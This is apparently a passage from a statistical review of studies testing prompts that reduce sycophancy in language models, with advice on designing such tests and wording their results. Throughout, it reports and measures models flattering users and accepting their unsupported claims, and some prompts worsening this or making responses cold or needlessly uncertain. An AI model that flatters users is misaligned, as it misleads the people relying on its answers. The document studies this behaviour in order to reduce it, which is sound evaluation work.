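*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) studied how the phrasing of a message affects sycophancy. It used 40 yes-or-no questions without a clear answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. Each question came with ten statements of the same claim or its opposite, ranging from a plain assertion to one that began "I am convinced that", which made 440 prompts in total. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every prompt ten times. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also each scored every response from 0 to 15.

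The models were far less sycophantic when answering a question than when responding to a statement of the same claim. Dubois and colleagues therefore tried turning statements into questions. In the one-step version, the model follows a system prompt to restate the user's message as a question and then answer it. In the two-step version, a separate model rewrites the message as a question, and the answering model receives only that question. They compared both versions with a prompt to respond "without being sycophantic" and with a control prompt that had no such instruction.

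| Condition | Coefficient | Odds of exceeding any given score, relative to control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.13 | 1 |
| Told not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| One-step rewriting | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Two-step rewriting | −0.55 | 0.19 |

The coefficients are on the log odds scale, so the difference between two of them is a log odds ratio. For the plain instruction, the difference is 0.51 − 1.13 = −0.62, or an odds ratio of 0.54, which is close to the pooled odds ratio of 0.46 in the invented data. Both kinds of rewriting did better than the plain instruction.

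The paper describes these methods as reducing sycophancy across models, but its analysis can't show that they do so in each model. In the February 2026 version, the regression equation adds separate terms for the condition, the topic, the model and the grader. It lacks the random slope discussed in the section on pooling, so it estimates a single effect of each prompt for all three models. Separate estimates for each model would still have covered only two providers.

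Low sycophancy scores are another reason for caution about the results for individual models. The median was 1 out of 15, so many responses had little or no room to improve, and GPT-5, the least sycophantic of the three models, had the least.

The published 95% intervals extend only about 0.03 to either side of each coefficient, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Each condition has 10,560 scores, because three models answered 176 of the prompts ten times and both graders scored every response. But if those 176 prompts include all 11 versions of each question, they come from only 16 questions, with about 660 scores each. The equation has no term for the question, so it treats those scores as independent. It also counts the two graders' scores of the same response as separate observations.

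Even when every condition uses the same questions, differences in how well the prompt works from one question to the next still add uncertainty. If the plain instruction's effect varied between questions with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log odds, that alone would give a margin of about ±0.25 with 16 questions, roughly ten times the published margin. If the effect varied by the same amount between models, that would give a margin of ±0.57 with three models. The combined margin would be about ±0.62, as large as the instruction's whole effect. The one-step effect of 0.97 and the two-step effect of 1.68 would still be distinguishable from zero.

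The choice of grader also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5's coefficient as a grader was 1.44 higher than GPT-5's, more than twice the effect of the plain instruction. A constant gap doesn't bias the comparison between prompts, but the equation also assumes that the improvement was the same under both graders. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of *Ask Don't Tell* for general readers suggests that developers add the rewriting instruction to their system prompts. It also warns that the study used single messages and synthetic prompts, so the benefit may differ in real conversations.

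In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) tested nine open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. They presented the same situations in eight ways, one of which asked the model to make its "own independent judgment" instead of following the user's perspective. On a subset of the items, this request lowered agreement with users' unsupported claims by 19.6 percentage points. On posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, it lowered the share of verdicts in the poster's favour by only 4.2 points.

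Huang and colleagues also tried two rewordings of the request. The average falls were 18.2 and 2.9 points, so the direction of the effect didn't depend on the exact words. This somewhat eases the concern about wording raised in the previous section, although the rewordings were close to the original. Very small effects were less stable. An added line about the user's distress lowered agreement with unsupported claims by 0.8 points in its original wording but raised it by 1.4 points on average when reworded.

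These figures are for each set of items, not for each model. The paper shows results for individual models in heat maps and says that the request *tends* to reduce sycophancy, but it does not test whether the effect differs between models.

### An effect in every model tested

The best evidence that a prompt can work across many providers comes from Pulipaka and colleagues. Their prompt to prioritise accuracy lowered sycophancy in all eight models, by 24 to 57 points. When they compared the two arms scenario by scenario, every p-value was below 10⁻²³.

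Besides the 390 sycophancy scenarios, the benchmark has 110 written to test something else, which the grader also scored for sycophancy. The sycophancy rate fell on these too, in all eight models, by 9 to 49 points. The claim that this prompt reduces sycophancy in every tested model is therefore well supported, at least as this grader measures it.

The paper doesn't test whether the effect's size differs between models, but its published counts allow such a test. The odds ratios range from 0.02 for Grok 4.6 to 0.19 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 when the two arms are treated as separate samples. A standard heterogeneity test gives a p-value below 0.0001, so the effect almost certainly differs between models. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects, τ, is about 0.54 on the log-odds scale.

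For a new model, these results give a 95% prediction interval for the odds ratio of 0.02 to 0.36. If that model was sycophantic in half of its conversations without the prompt, its rate with the prompt would be between 2% and 26%. In the invented data, a similar τ of 0.5 produced an interval from 0.06 to 3.7, which included a large increase in sycophancy. The real effects vary about as much, but their average is large enough that even a much weaker effect would be a clear improvement.

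This prediction treats OpenAI's two models as separate and assumes a new model would be exchangeable with the eight. It also covers only this prompt and this way of measuring sycophancy. The prompt's rules on holding a position under pressure and on writing drafts for the user resemble the rules the grader applies. A vaguer request to be accurate might reduce sycophancy less.

### A side effect that varied between models

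Pulipaka and colleagues also measured *calibrated validation*, or CV. A response passes if it acknowledges the feelings and circumstances the user has shared, describes them accurately and leaves decisions to the user. For example, a response fails if the user says they are frightened of being demoted and it offers a plan for the meeting without addressing the fear. A response also fails if it invents or exaggerates the user's distress. It can tell the user that they are wrong and still pass.

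They use the term *paternalism trap* for responses that stick to the facts but are cold or dismissive. The accuracy prompt made most of the models more prone to such responses. The table shows how much the CV failure rate changed with the prompt, first on the 110 scenarios designed to test CV and then on the 390 designed to test sycophancy.

| Model | Change on 110 CV scenarios (points) | Two-sided p | Change on 390 sycophancy scenarios (points) |
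|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +36.4 | below 10⁻⁹ | +27.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +24.5 | below 10⁻⁶ | +19.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +14.5 | below 0.001 | +15.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | +13.6 | 0.04 | +10.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +11.0 | 0.004 | +8.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +4.5 | 0.30 | +8.0 |
| Kimi K3 | +4.5 | 0.27 | −1.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | +2.7 | 0.55 | +5.2 |

Across all 500 scenarios, the odds ratios for CV failure vary much more than those for sycophancy. The estimate of τ is 0.96, and the 95% prediction interval for a new model runs from 0.35 to about 53. A rise in cold responses is more likely than a fall, but the interval includes both an improvement and a drastic deterioration. An evaluator could therefore be fairly confident that the prompt would reduce sycophancy in a ninth model, but not that it would increase cold responses.

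Other prompts also caused the side effect in some models. On a subset of 200 scenarios, a three-sentence accuracy prompt increased CV failures in three of four models, and a version that explicitly allowed warmth increased them in two. The measured rates also depend on which model plays the user. When GPT-6 Astra replaced the benchmark's usual simulator, DeepSeek's CV failure rate with the accuracy prompt rose from 17% to 42%. The stronger simulator gave the model more feelings to respond to, so tests with the usual one may miss failures that real users would notice.

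Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a third prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. On the 390 sycophancy scenarios, it reduced sycophancy in all four models tested, by 19 to 40 points, and didn't significantly change CV failures in any of them. They present the result as an example of what a targeted prompt can achieve, because they had adjusted the prompt by hand to score well on their own rubric.

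The supplementary results suggest that the benefit depends on the type of scenario. On the 110 CV scenarios, this prompt reduced sycophancy by 18 points for Gemini, but by only about 3 points for DeepSeek and GLM, and not at all for GPT-6 Astra, so the four models' agreement on one set of items did not reliably predict their results on another. With so few scenarios, the true reductions could be several points larger or smaller. The original accuracy prompt did reduce sycophancy substantially on the CV scenarios.

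### Did the small effects hold up with more data?

The CV results also resemble the pattern in the invented evaluation. Failures increased in all eight models on the 110 scenarios, but three of the increases were not significant, and those three models had very few failures to begin with. A sign test on the eight directions gives a two-sided p-value of 0.008 if the results are independent. The other 390 scenarios provide a larger second test with the same models, prompt and grader.

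Of the three models with non-significant increases on the first set of scenarios, two also showed increases on the additional scenarios. GLM's failures rose from 13 to 33 on these, and DeepSeek's from 20 to 51. Over all 500 scenarios, both increases were significant (p = 0.002 for GLM and below 0.0001 for DeepSeek). Kimi K3's failures doubled from 5 to 10 on the first set but fell from 21 to 17 on the second, and its failure rate over all 500 rose by 0.2 percentage points.

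The unanimous result on the small set therefore indicated a real and widespread effect, but it would have been wrong to conclude that every model showed it. Nothing in the small test singled out Kimi, whose increase was as large as DeepSeek's and had a slightly lower p-value.

This is only one case, and it concerns a side effect rather than a reduction in sycophancy. The second set of scenarios also had a different purpose, so the comparison isn't an exact replication. None of the five studies retested a small, non-significant reduction in sycophancy with more items, so they can't show how often such reductions persist.

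### Prompts that helped some models and harmed others

A prompt can also have large effects in opposite directions. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured several forms of social sycophancy, including emotional validation, indirect advice and acceptance of the user's assumptions. They tried instructing models to do these things less "when it is appropriate to do so", and report the results for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

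One set of items consists of statements with an unsupported assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". Without the instruction, GPT-4o accepted the assumption 84% of the time and Llama 81%. With the instruction, GPT-4o's rate rose to 98% and Llama's fell to 0%. (The paper subtracts 50 points from these rates and reports them as scores between −0.50 and 0.50.) Averaging the two models would give a fall of about 34 points, which would hide the rise in GPT-4o's rate and understate the fall in Llama's.

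Cheng and colleagues explain that the instruction tends to push a model towards affirming either nearly everything or nearly nothing, regardless of context. Rates of 98% and 0% are so extreme that an evaluator should read the responses before drawing conclusions about either model. But the set has too many statements for sampling error to explain the difference.

The instruction made both models give much more direct advice. It also had a harmful effect on both. When two people described opposite sides of the same conflict, the models became more likely to validate both of them. The share of conflicts in which this happened rose from 69% to 97% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 73% for Llama. Only one of the models improved on unsupported assumptions.

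Rewriting the user's message in the third person gave more uniform results. In GPT-4o and two Llama models, it reduced validation and indirectness on general advice questions and on posts by people in the wrong. But on those posts, all three models accepted the user's framing more often, by 4 to 9 points. Dubois and colleagues also tested a third-person rewrite on messages that began with phrases such as "I believe", and found that it reduced the odds of a higher sycophancy score by about 20%, compared with 50% for the plain instruction.

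Huang and colleagues appear to have used the same collection of statements with unsupported assumptions, yet their request for independent judgment reduced agreement by about 20 points overall. They asked only for "agree" or "disagree", while Cheng and colleagues graded full responses. The instructions and most of the models also differed. The two results are compatible, but neither is a good basis for predicting the other.

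Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026), in *Beacon*, report the least encouraging results. Twelve models chose between a principled and a sycophantic response to 75 messages. The researchers then wrote a preamble for each model to counter its most common errors and ran the test again. Accuracy, the share of items on which a model chose the principled response, fell in six models, rose in two and stayed the same in four:

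| Model | Correct without preamble (of 75) | Correct with preamble | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B | 72 | 73 | +1 |
| DeepSeek Chat V3.1 | 71 | 70 | −1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70 | 69 | −1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70 | 46 | −24 |
| GPT-4o | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 59 | −7 |
| Mistral 7B | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| Cohere Command R+ | 65 | 61 | −4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 | 54 | −8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 17 | +5 |
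| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that the preambles were mostly harmful. The direction of the changes alone is weak evidence for this, because six scores fell and two rose, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.29 on a sign test. Three of the eight changes were by a single item. Only Gemma's loss of 24 items would be significant on a paired test however its individual answers changed. For Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro, significance depends on how many answers changed in each direction, which can't be worked out from the totals.

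The test also had little chance of detecting an improvement in the better models. Five of them made between three and five errors without a preamble, so even removing every error would not have been statistically significant on a two-sided paired test. Pandey and colleagues attribute the very low scores of GPT-OSS and Gemini 1.5 Pro mainly to answers in the wrong format, so a preamble that helped a model follow the format would look as if it had reduced sycophancy.

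Every model received a different preamble, so this tests a method of writing prompts rather than one prompt across providers. The method failed even though the researchers had seen each model's errors before writing its preamble. They also cite *BrokenMath*, a benchmark of sycophancy in mathematics, as evidence that the behaviour is hard to change by prompting.

Pulipaka and colleagues got much better results, so this resistance isn't universal. They tested newer models that had more sycophancy to remove, and they scored whole conversations instead of a choice between two finished responses. Any of these differences, or the prompts themselves, could explain the contrast.

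### The studies side by side

None of the studies reports a formal test of whether the prompt's effect on sycophancy differs between models. The result for Pulipaka and colleagues in the last column comes from the calculation above.

| Study and prompt | Models (providers) | Items | Baseline | Direction with the prompt | Heterogeneity tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, plain instruction and rewriting as a question | 3 (2) | 176 prompts, ten answers each | Median score of 1 out of 15 over the whole study | Less sycophancy on average, with no separate estimates for each model | No |
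| Huang and colleagues, request for independent judgment | 9 (4) | Subsets of two item sets | 42% to 67% in three published examples | Less sycophancy on both item sets, with individual models shown only in heat maps | No |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, accuracy prompt | 8 (7) | 390 conversations | 26% to 64% | Less sycophancy in all eight | No, but the published counts give p < 0.0001 |
| Cheng and colleagues, instruction to be less affirming | 2 (2) | Four item sets | 84% and 81% on unsupported assumptions | More acceptance of assumptions in GPT-4o, less in Llama | No |
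| Pandey and colleagues, a different preamble for each model | 12 (7) | 75 forced choices | 0% to 96% correct | Better in two, worse in six, unchanged in four | No |

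## How should the next test be designed and its result worded?

The clearest result among those five studies came from testing eight models on 390 sycophancy scenarios each. Few evaluators can afford a test that large, so they have to choose whether to add providers, items or answers per item.

### Dividing the budget

The variance of the average effect across providers, which is its squared standard error, is:

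(τ² + v/n) / k

Here k is the number of providers, n is the number of items per arm, v/n is the sampling variance of one provider's result, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across providers. Suppose τ is 3 percentage points and the prompt lowers sycophancy from 12% to 6% on average. With 50 items per arm, v/n is 32.4 squared points, so the standard error with five providers is √((9 + 32.4)/5), or about 2.9 points.

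| Providers | Items per arm | Total responses | Standard error, independent errors | Standard error, correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 500 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 25 | 500 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 1,000 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 5 | unlimited | unlimited | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The formula assumes that the providers are like a random sample from a population, that their results are equally precise and independent, and that τ is known. If the claim is only about the five tested models, the formula has no τ² term and the first standard error becomes 2.5 points.

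If errors are independent, testing ten providers on 25 items each is slightly better than testing five on 50. But if every provider answers the same split of items, halving the number of items increases the error they share. A correlation of only 0.03 between providers' errors is enough to cancel the advantage of using ten. Giving both arms the same items removes most of this problem. Giving each provider its own items also works, but it makes providers harder to compare. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) proves, under simple assumptions, that the estimated difference between two models is most precise when they share as many items as possible.

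Twenty-five items also give almost no information about an individual provider, since a 12% baseline would produce about three sycophantic responses. An evaluator needs more items to make claims about particular models and more providers to generalise beyond them. With τ at 3 points, five providers could not give 80% power to detect a general average fall of 3 points even with unlimited items, and at least eight would be needed.

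### Why repeated answers can't replace new items

Asking one item a thousand times in each arm would measure the prompt's effect very precisely, but only for that item. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Collecting four answers to each question halves the variance of the average score, while using the same number of responses to ask four times as many questions cuts it to a quarter. Even unlimited answers per question can't remove more than two thirds of the variance.

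*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the general rule. For a total of T responses, with M responses per item, the variance is:

(M × V<sub>between</sub> + V<sub>within</sub>) / T

V<sub>between</sub> is the variation between items, and V<sub>within</sub> is the variation between answers to the same item. In a paired test of a prompt, V<sub>between</sub> is how much the prompt's effect differs from item to item. The variance is lowest when M is 1.

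This leaves out the cost of writing and checking new items. If an item costs c times as much as a response, the best number of responses per item is about √(c × V<sub>within</sub>/V<sub>between</sub>). V<sub>within</sub>/V<sub>between</sub> is 2 in Miller's example, so if an item cost as much as eight responses, four responses per item would be best.

Miller also warns against lowering a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, just to reduce noise. Lowering it can change the behaviour being measured, and in one of his examples it triples the variation between questions.

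A small pilot can show where the noise comes from. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used one to divide a budget on MMLU among questions, wordings and repeats. Using the same budget for three repeats per question gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. On a safety benchmark, the choice of grader was the largest source of variance, and more items would not have reduced it. This variance matters less when comparing arms, because a grader's constant strictness cancels out. A second grader is therefore most useful if the pilot shows that graders disagree about the prompt's *effect*.

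### What to settle before collecting data

The first step is to run a pilot without the prompt to find which models score near the floor. The evaluator can then switch to longer conversations or harder items before seeing any effect of the prompt. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) allows such adjustments if the researcher writes the rule down in advance, for example to switch items if the pilot score is below a stated level.

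The evaluator then chooses the smallest effect that would matter and records the expected direction, the main outcome, the statistical test and the exact model versions. Vaccaro's template also requires the full text of every prompt, the grader's version and instructions, how refusals and garbled responses will be handled, and the number of prompts tried during development. If the study aims to show that a result generalises, the evaluator has to name every model beforehand and report the results for all of them.

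Vaccaro shows why with a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned earlier. Across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to its reverse. A researcher could pick three models from that range and report "consistent evidence" across model families.

Cheap experiments make it easier to search for a favourable result, as Vaccaro points out in reply to the usual objection that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute. A harder problem is that an evaluator can search first and then register the winner. Disclosing the development history helps only if the evaluator is honest.

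Developing the prompt on provider A's model and testing it on the others is a partial solution. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) goes further by running the final test on the first eligible model released after registration, which nobody could have tuned a prompt to. The researchers tried 11 configurations on models from four providers, using two tasks with no real effect to find. In one task, a model judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. False effects found on one model failed to appear on the next in 32 of 44 cases on that task and 17 of 23 on the other. The median wait for a new model was 10.3 days.

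Regression to the mean explains part of this success. On the diary task, a false effect meant choosing the second day at least 53% of the time, and 44 of the 184 usable combinations (24%) reached that threshold. After a false effect, the next model reached it 27% of the time, hardly more than the overall 24%. Most of the false effects were therefore probably due to chance, and testing new items on the same model might have exposed many of them too. Testing on a later model is still a good safeguard, and for a prompt it also provides evidence about a model the evaluator has never seen.

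### A control prompt and a check for side effects

Comparing an anti-sycophancy prompt with no prompt can't show whether the prompt's content matters. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) used a mild prompt of 30 words and an assertive one of 62, so a difference between their results could come from tone, content or length. A third arm with a neutral prompt of similar length helps to separate these effects. As controls, *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) used a long prompt without the strategies under test, and *Explain-then-Process* (2025), a study of grammar judgments, used an explanation of an irrelevant rule. If the anti-sycophancy prompt also shortens responses, the evaluator needs another control that only asks for brevity.

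The test should also include users who are right. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured unjustified changes, where the model drops a correct answer because the user objects without giving a reason, and justified changes, where it corrects a wrong answer after seeing evidence. On a fact-checking task, training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure reduced unjustified changes by 32.9 points but also reduced justified ones by 48.9 to 53.7 points. This trade-off isn't inevitable, because on questions about little-known subjects the same kind of training cut unjustified changes by 41.9 points while justified ones became more common.

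*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested both sides of each topic, such as a user who believes the Earth is flat and one who believes it is round. Altering a model's internal activations to make it less agreeable reduced its agreement with correct statements by 20% but hardly changed its agreement with false ones, which was already near zero. Testing only false statements would have missed the damage. Both studies used small open models and neither tested a prompt, but their measures work just as well for prompts. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) likewise recommends reporting how often models correct themselves alongside how often they give way.

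### Adding data without inflating false positives

If an evaluator doubles the number of items and tests again whenever the first result is non-significant, a prompt that does nothing has about an 8% chance of producing a significant result, not 5%. With five equally spaced looks at the data, the chance is about 14%. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) checked rankings of six equally good models 200 times, and the ordinary methods made an error in 30% to 51% of runs.

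A *group sequential test* fixes in advance how many times the data will be analysed, and uses a stricter significance threshold at each analysis than a single test would. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies Pocock's version to model evaluations. This version uses the same threshold at every analysis, about 0.029 for two analyses and 0.016 for five. The method assumes independent observations and a roughly normal test statistic, so it is a poor choice for models that score near the floor.

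Other methods let the evaluator stop at any time. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) describes an *e-process*, which works like a bet against the null hypothesis with a starting stake of 1. If the null hypothesis is true, the bettor can't expect the stake to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore claim an effect whenever the stake reaches 20, even if the test stopped because the testing budget ran out. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) offers an alternative that repeatedly calculates how likely a planned fixed-size test is to end up significant.

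None of these methods can be used on the invented evaluation, because nobody planned further looks before seeing its results. The simplest remedy is to treat it as a pilot and run another test with new items. If the smallest effect that matters is an average fall of 6 points across these five models, the new test would need about 71 items per arm for each provider to detect it with 80% power. This assumes independent errors and separate items in the two arms. For a claim about the average in a wider population, the test would need about 116 if τ were known to be 3 points, and somewhat more because τ is unknown.

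### Using a prompt on weak evidence

A company deciding whether to add a prompt needs the expected benefit to exceed the expected drawbacks, not p < 0.05. If a prompt costs almost nothing to run, is easy to remove and is more likely to help than harm, waiting for a conclusive test exposes more users to sycophantic responses. Conversely, a statistically significant gain of 0.1 points may not justify deployment, as Arviv and colleagues point out. A published claim that the prompt works across providers should meet a higher standard, because other people will rely on it for models and uses that the test didn't cover.

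The case for early adoption depends on the prompt doing little harm, and the main harm may be to responses that were fine without it. Suppose a prompt lowers sycophancy from 12% to 6%, which prevents 60 sycophantic responses per 1,000. The other 880 were already acceptable. If spoiling a good response is as bad as giving a sycophantic one, the prompt does more harm than good once it spoils more than about 7% of them. Testing 50 good responses and finding none spoiled would barely rule that out, because by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 6%.

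*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found a side effect of this kind. An anti-sycophancy instruction reduced errors that matched the user's false belief by up to 6.5 points in several settings. But with reasoning switched off, it also turned 21.8% of DeepSeek's correct answers and 20.9% of Doubao's into expressions of uncertainty, and a far smaller share of Qwen's. Needless uncertainty is usually less harmful than a wrong answer, so the instruction might still be worth using, but the trade-off clearly differs between providers. A company should therefore check for side effects on the model it uses, and preferably introduce the instruction in a random share of conversations first.

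### Wording the result

*evalci* produces a good basic sentence for comparing two models that gives the difference, its confidence interval, the test and p-value, and the number of items. A claim about several providers also needs the model versions, the baselines and some indication of how much the effect varied.

The table's first row uses the invented data. The second uses an invented variant in which only provider A's model is well above the floor. The third uses the results of Cheng and colleagues, and the last uses the earlier invented case in which only provider A's count changed.

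| Pattern | Reasonable wording | Overclaim | Underclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and imprecise | "Sycophancy fell in all five models, by 2 to 10 points, but no single fall was significant. The pooled odds ratio was 0.46 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.89, assuming independent errors)." | "The prompt reduces sycophancy in every provider's models." | "The prompt doesn't work, since no result was significant." |
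| Consistent but mostly at the floor | "Sycophancy fell in all five models, but four had at most three cases in 50 to begin with. Only provider A's test could have detected a reduction, and its result was inconclusive." | "The prompt works even on models that are rarely sycophantic." | "The prompt has no effect on models that are rarely sycophantic." |
| Mixed directions | "The instruction lowered acceptance of unsupported assumptions from 81% to 0% in Llama 3.3 70B and raised it from 84% to 98% in GPT-4o." | "The instruction lowers acceptance by 34 points on average." | "The instruction has no clear effect." |
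| Significant when pooled, driven by one provider | "The pooled fall was significant (p = 0.04), but all of it came from provider A, where cases fell from 20 to 5 out of 50. The other tests were too small to rule out a useful effect." | "The prompt reduces sycophancy across five providers (p = 0.04)." | "The result is just a fluke at one provider." |

In the last row, calling provider A's result a fluke would be unfair because its own p-value is about 0.001, or about 0.005 after correction for five tests.

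Leaving out models in turn, as with the GSM-Symbolic results, can reveal this last pattern. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared how four US and four Chinese models treated political requests relative to other harmful ones. The estimated gap between the two groups was 18.4 points with all eight models and −0.9 points without GPT-4o and Gemini. The eight-model gap wasn't significant (p = 0.24), but a reader who saw only that estimate would not have known that it depended on two models.
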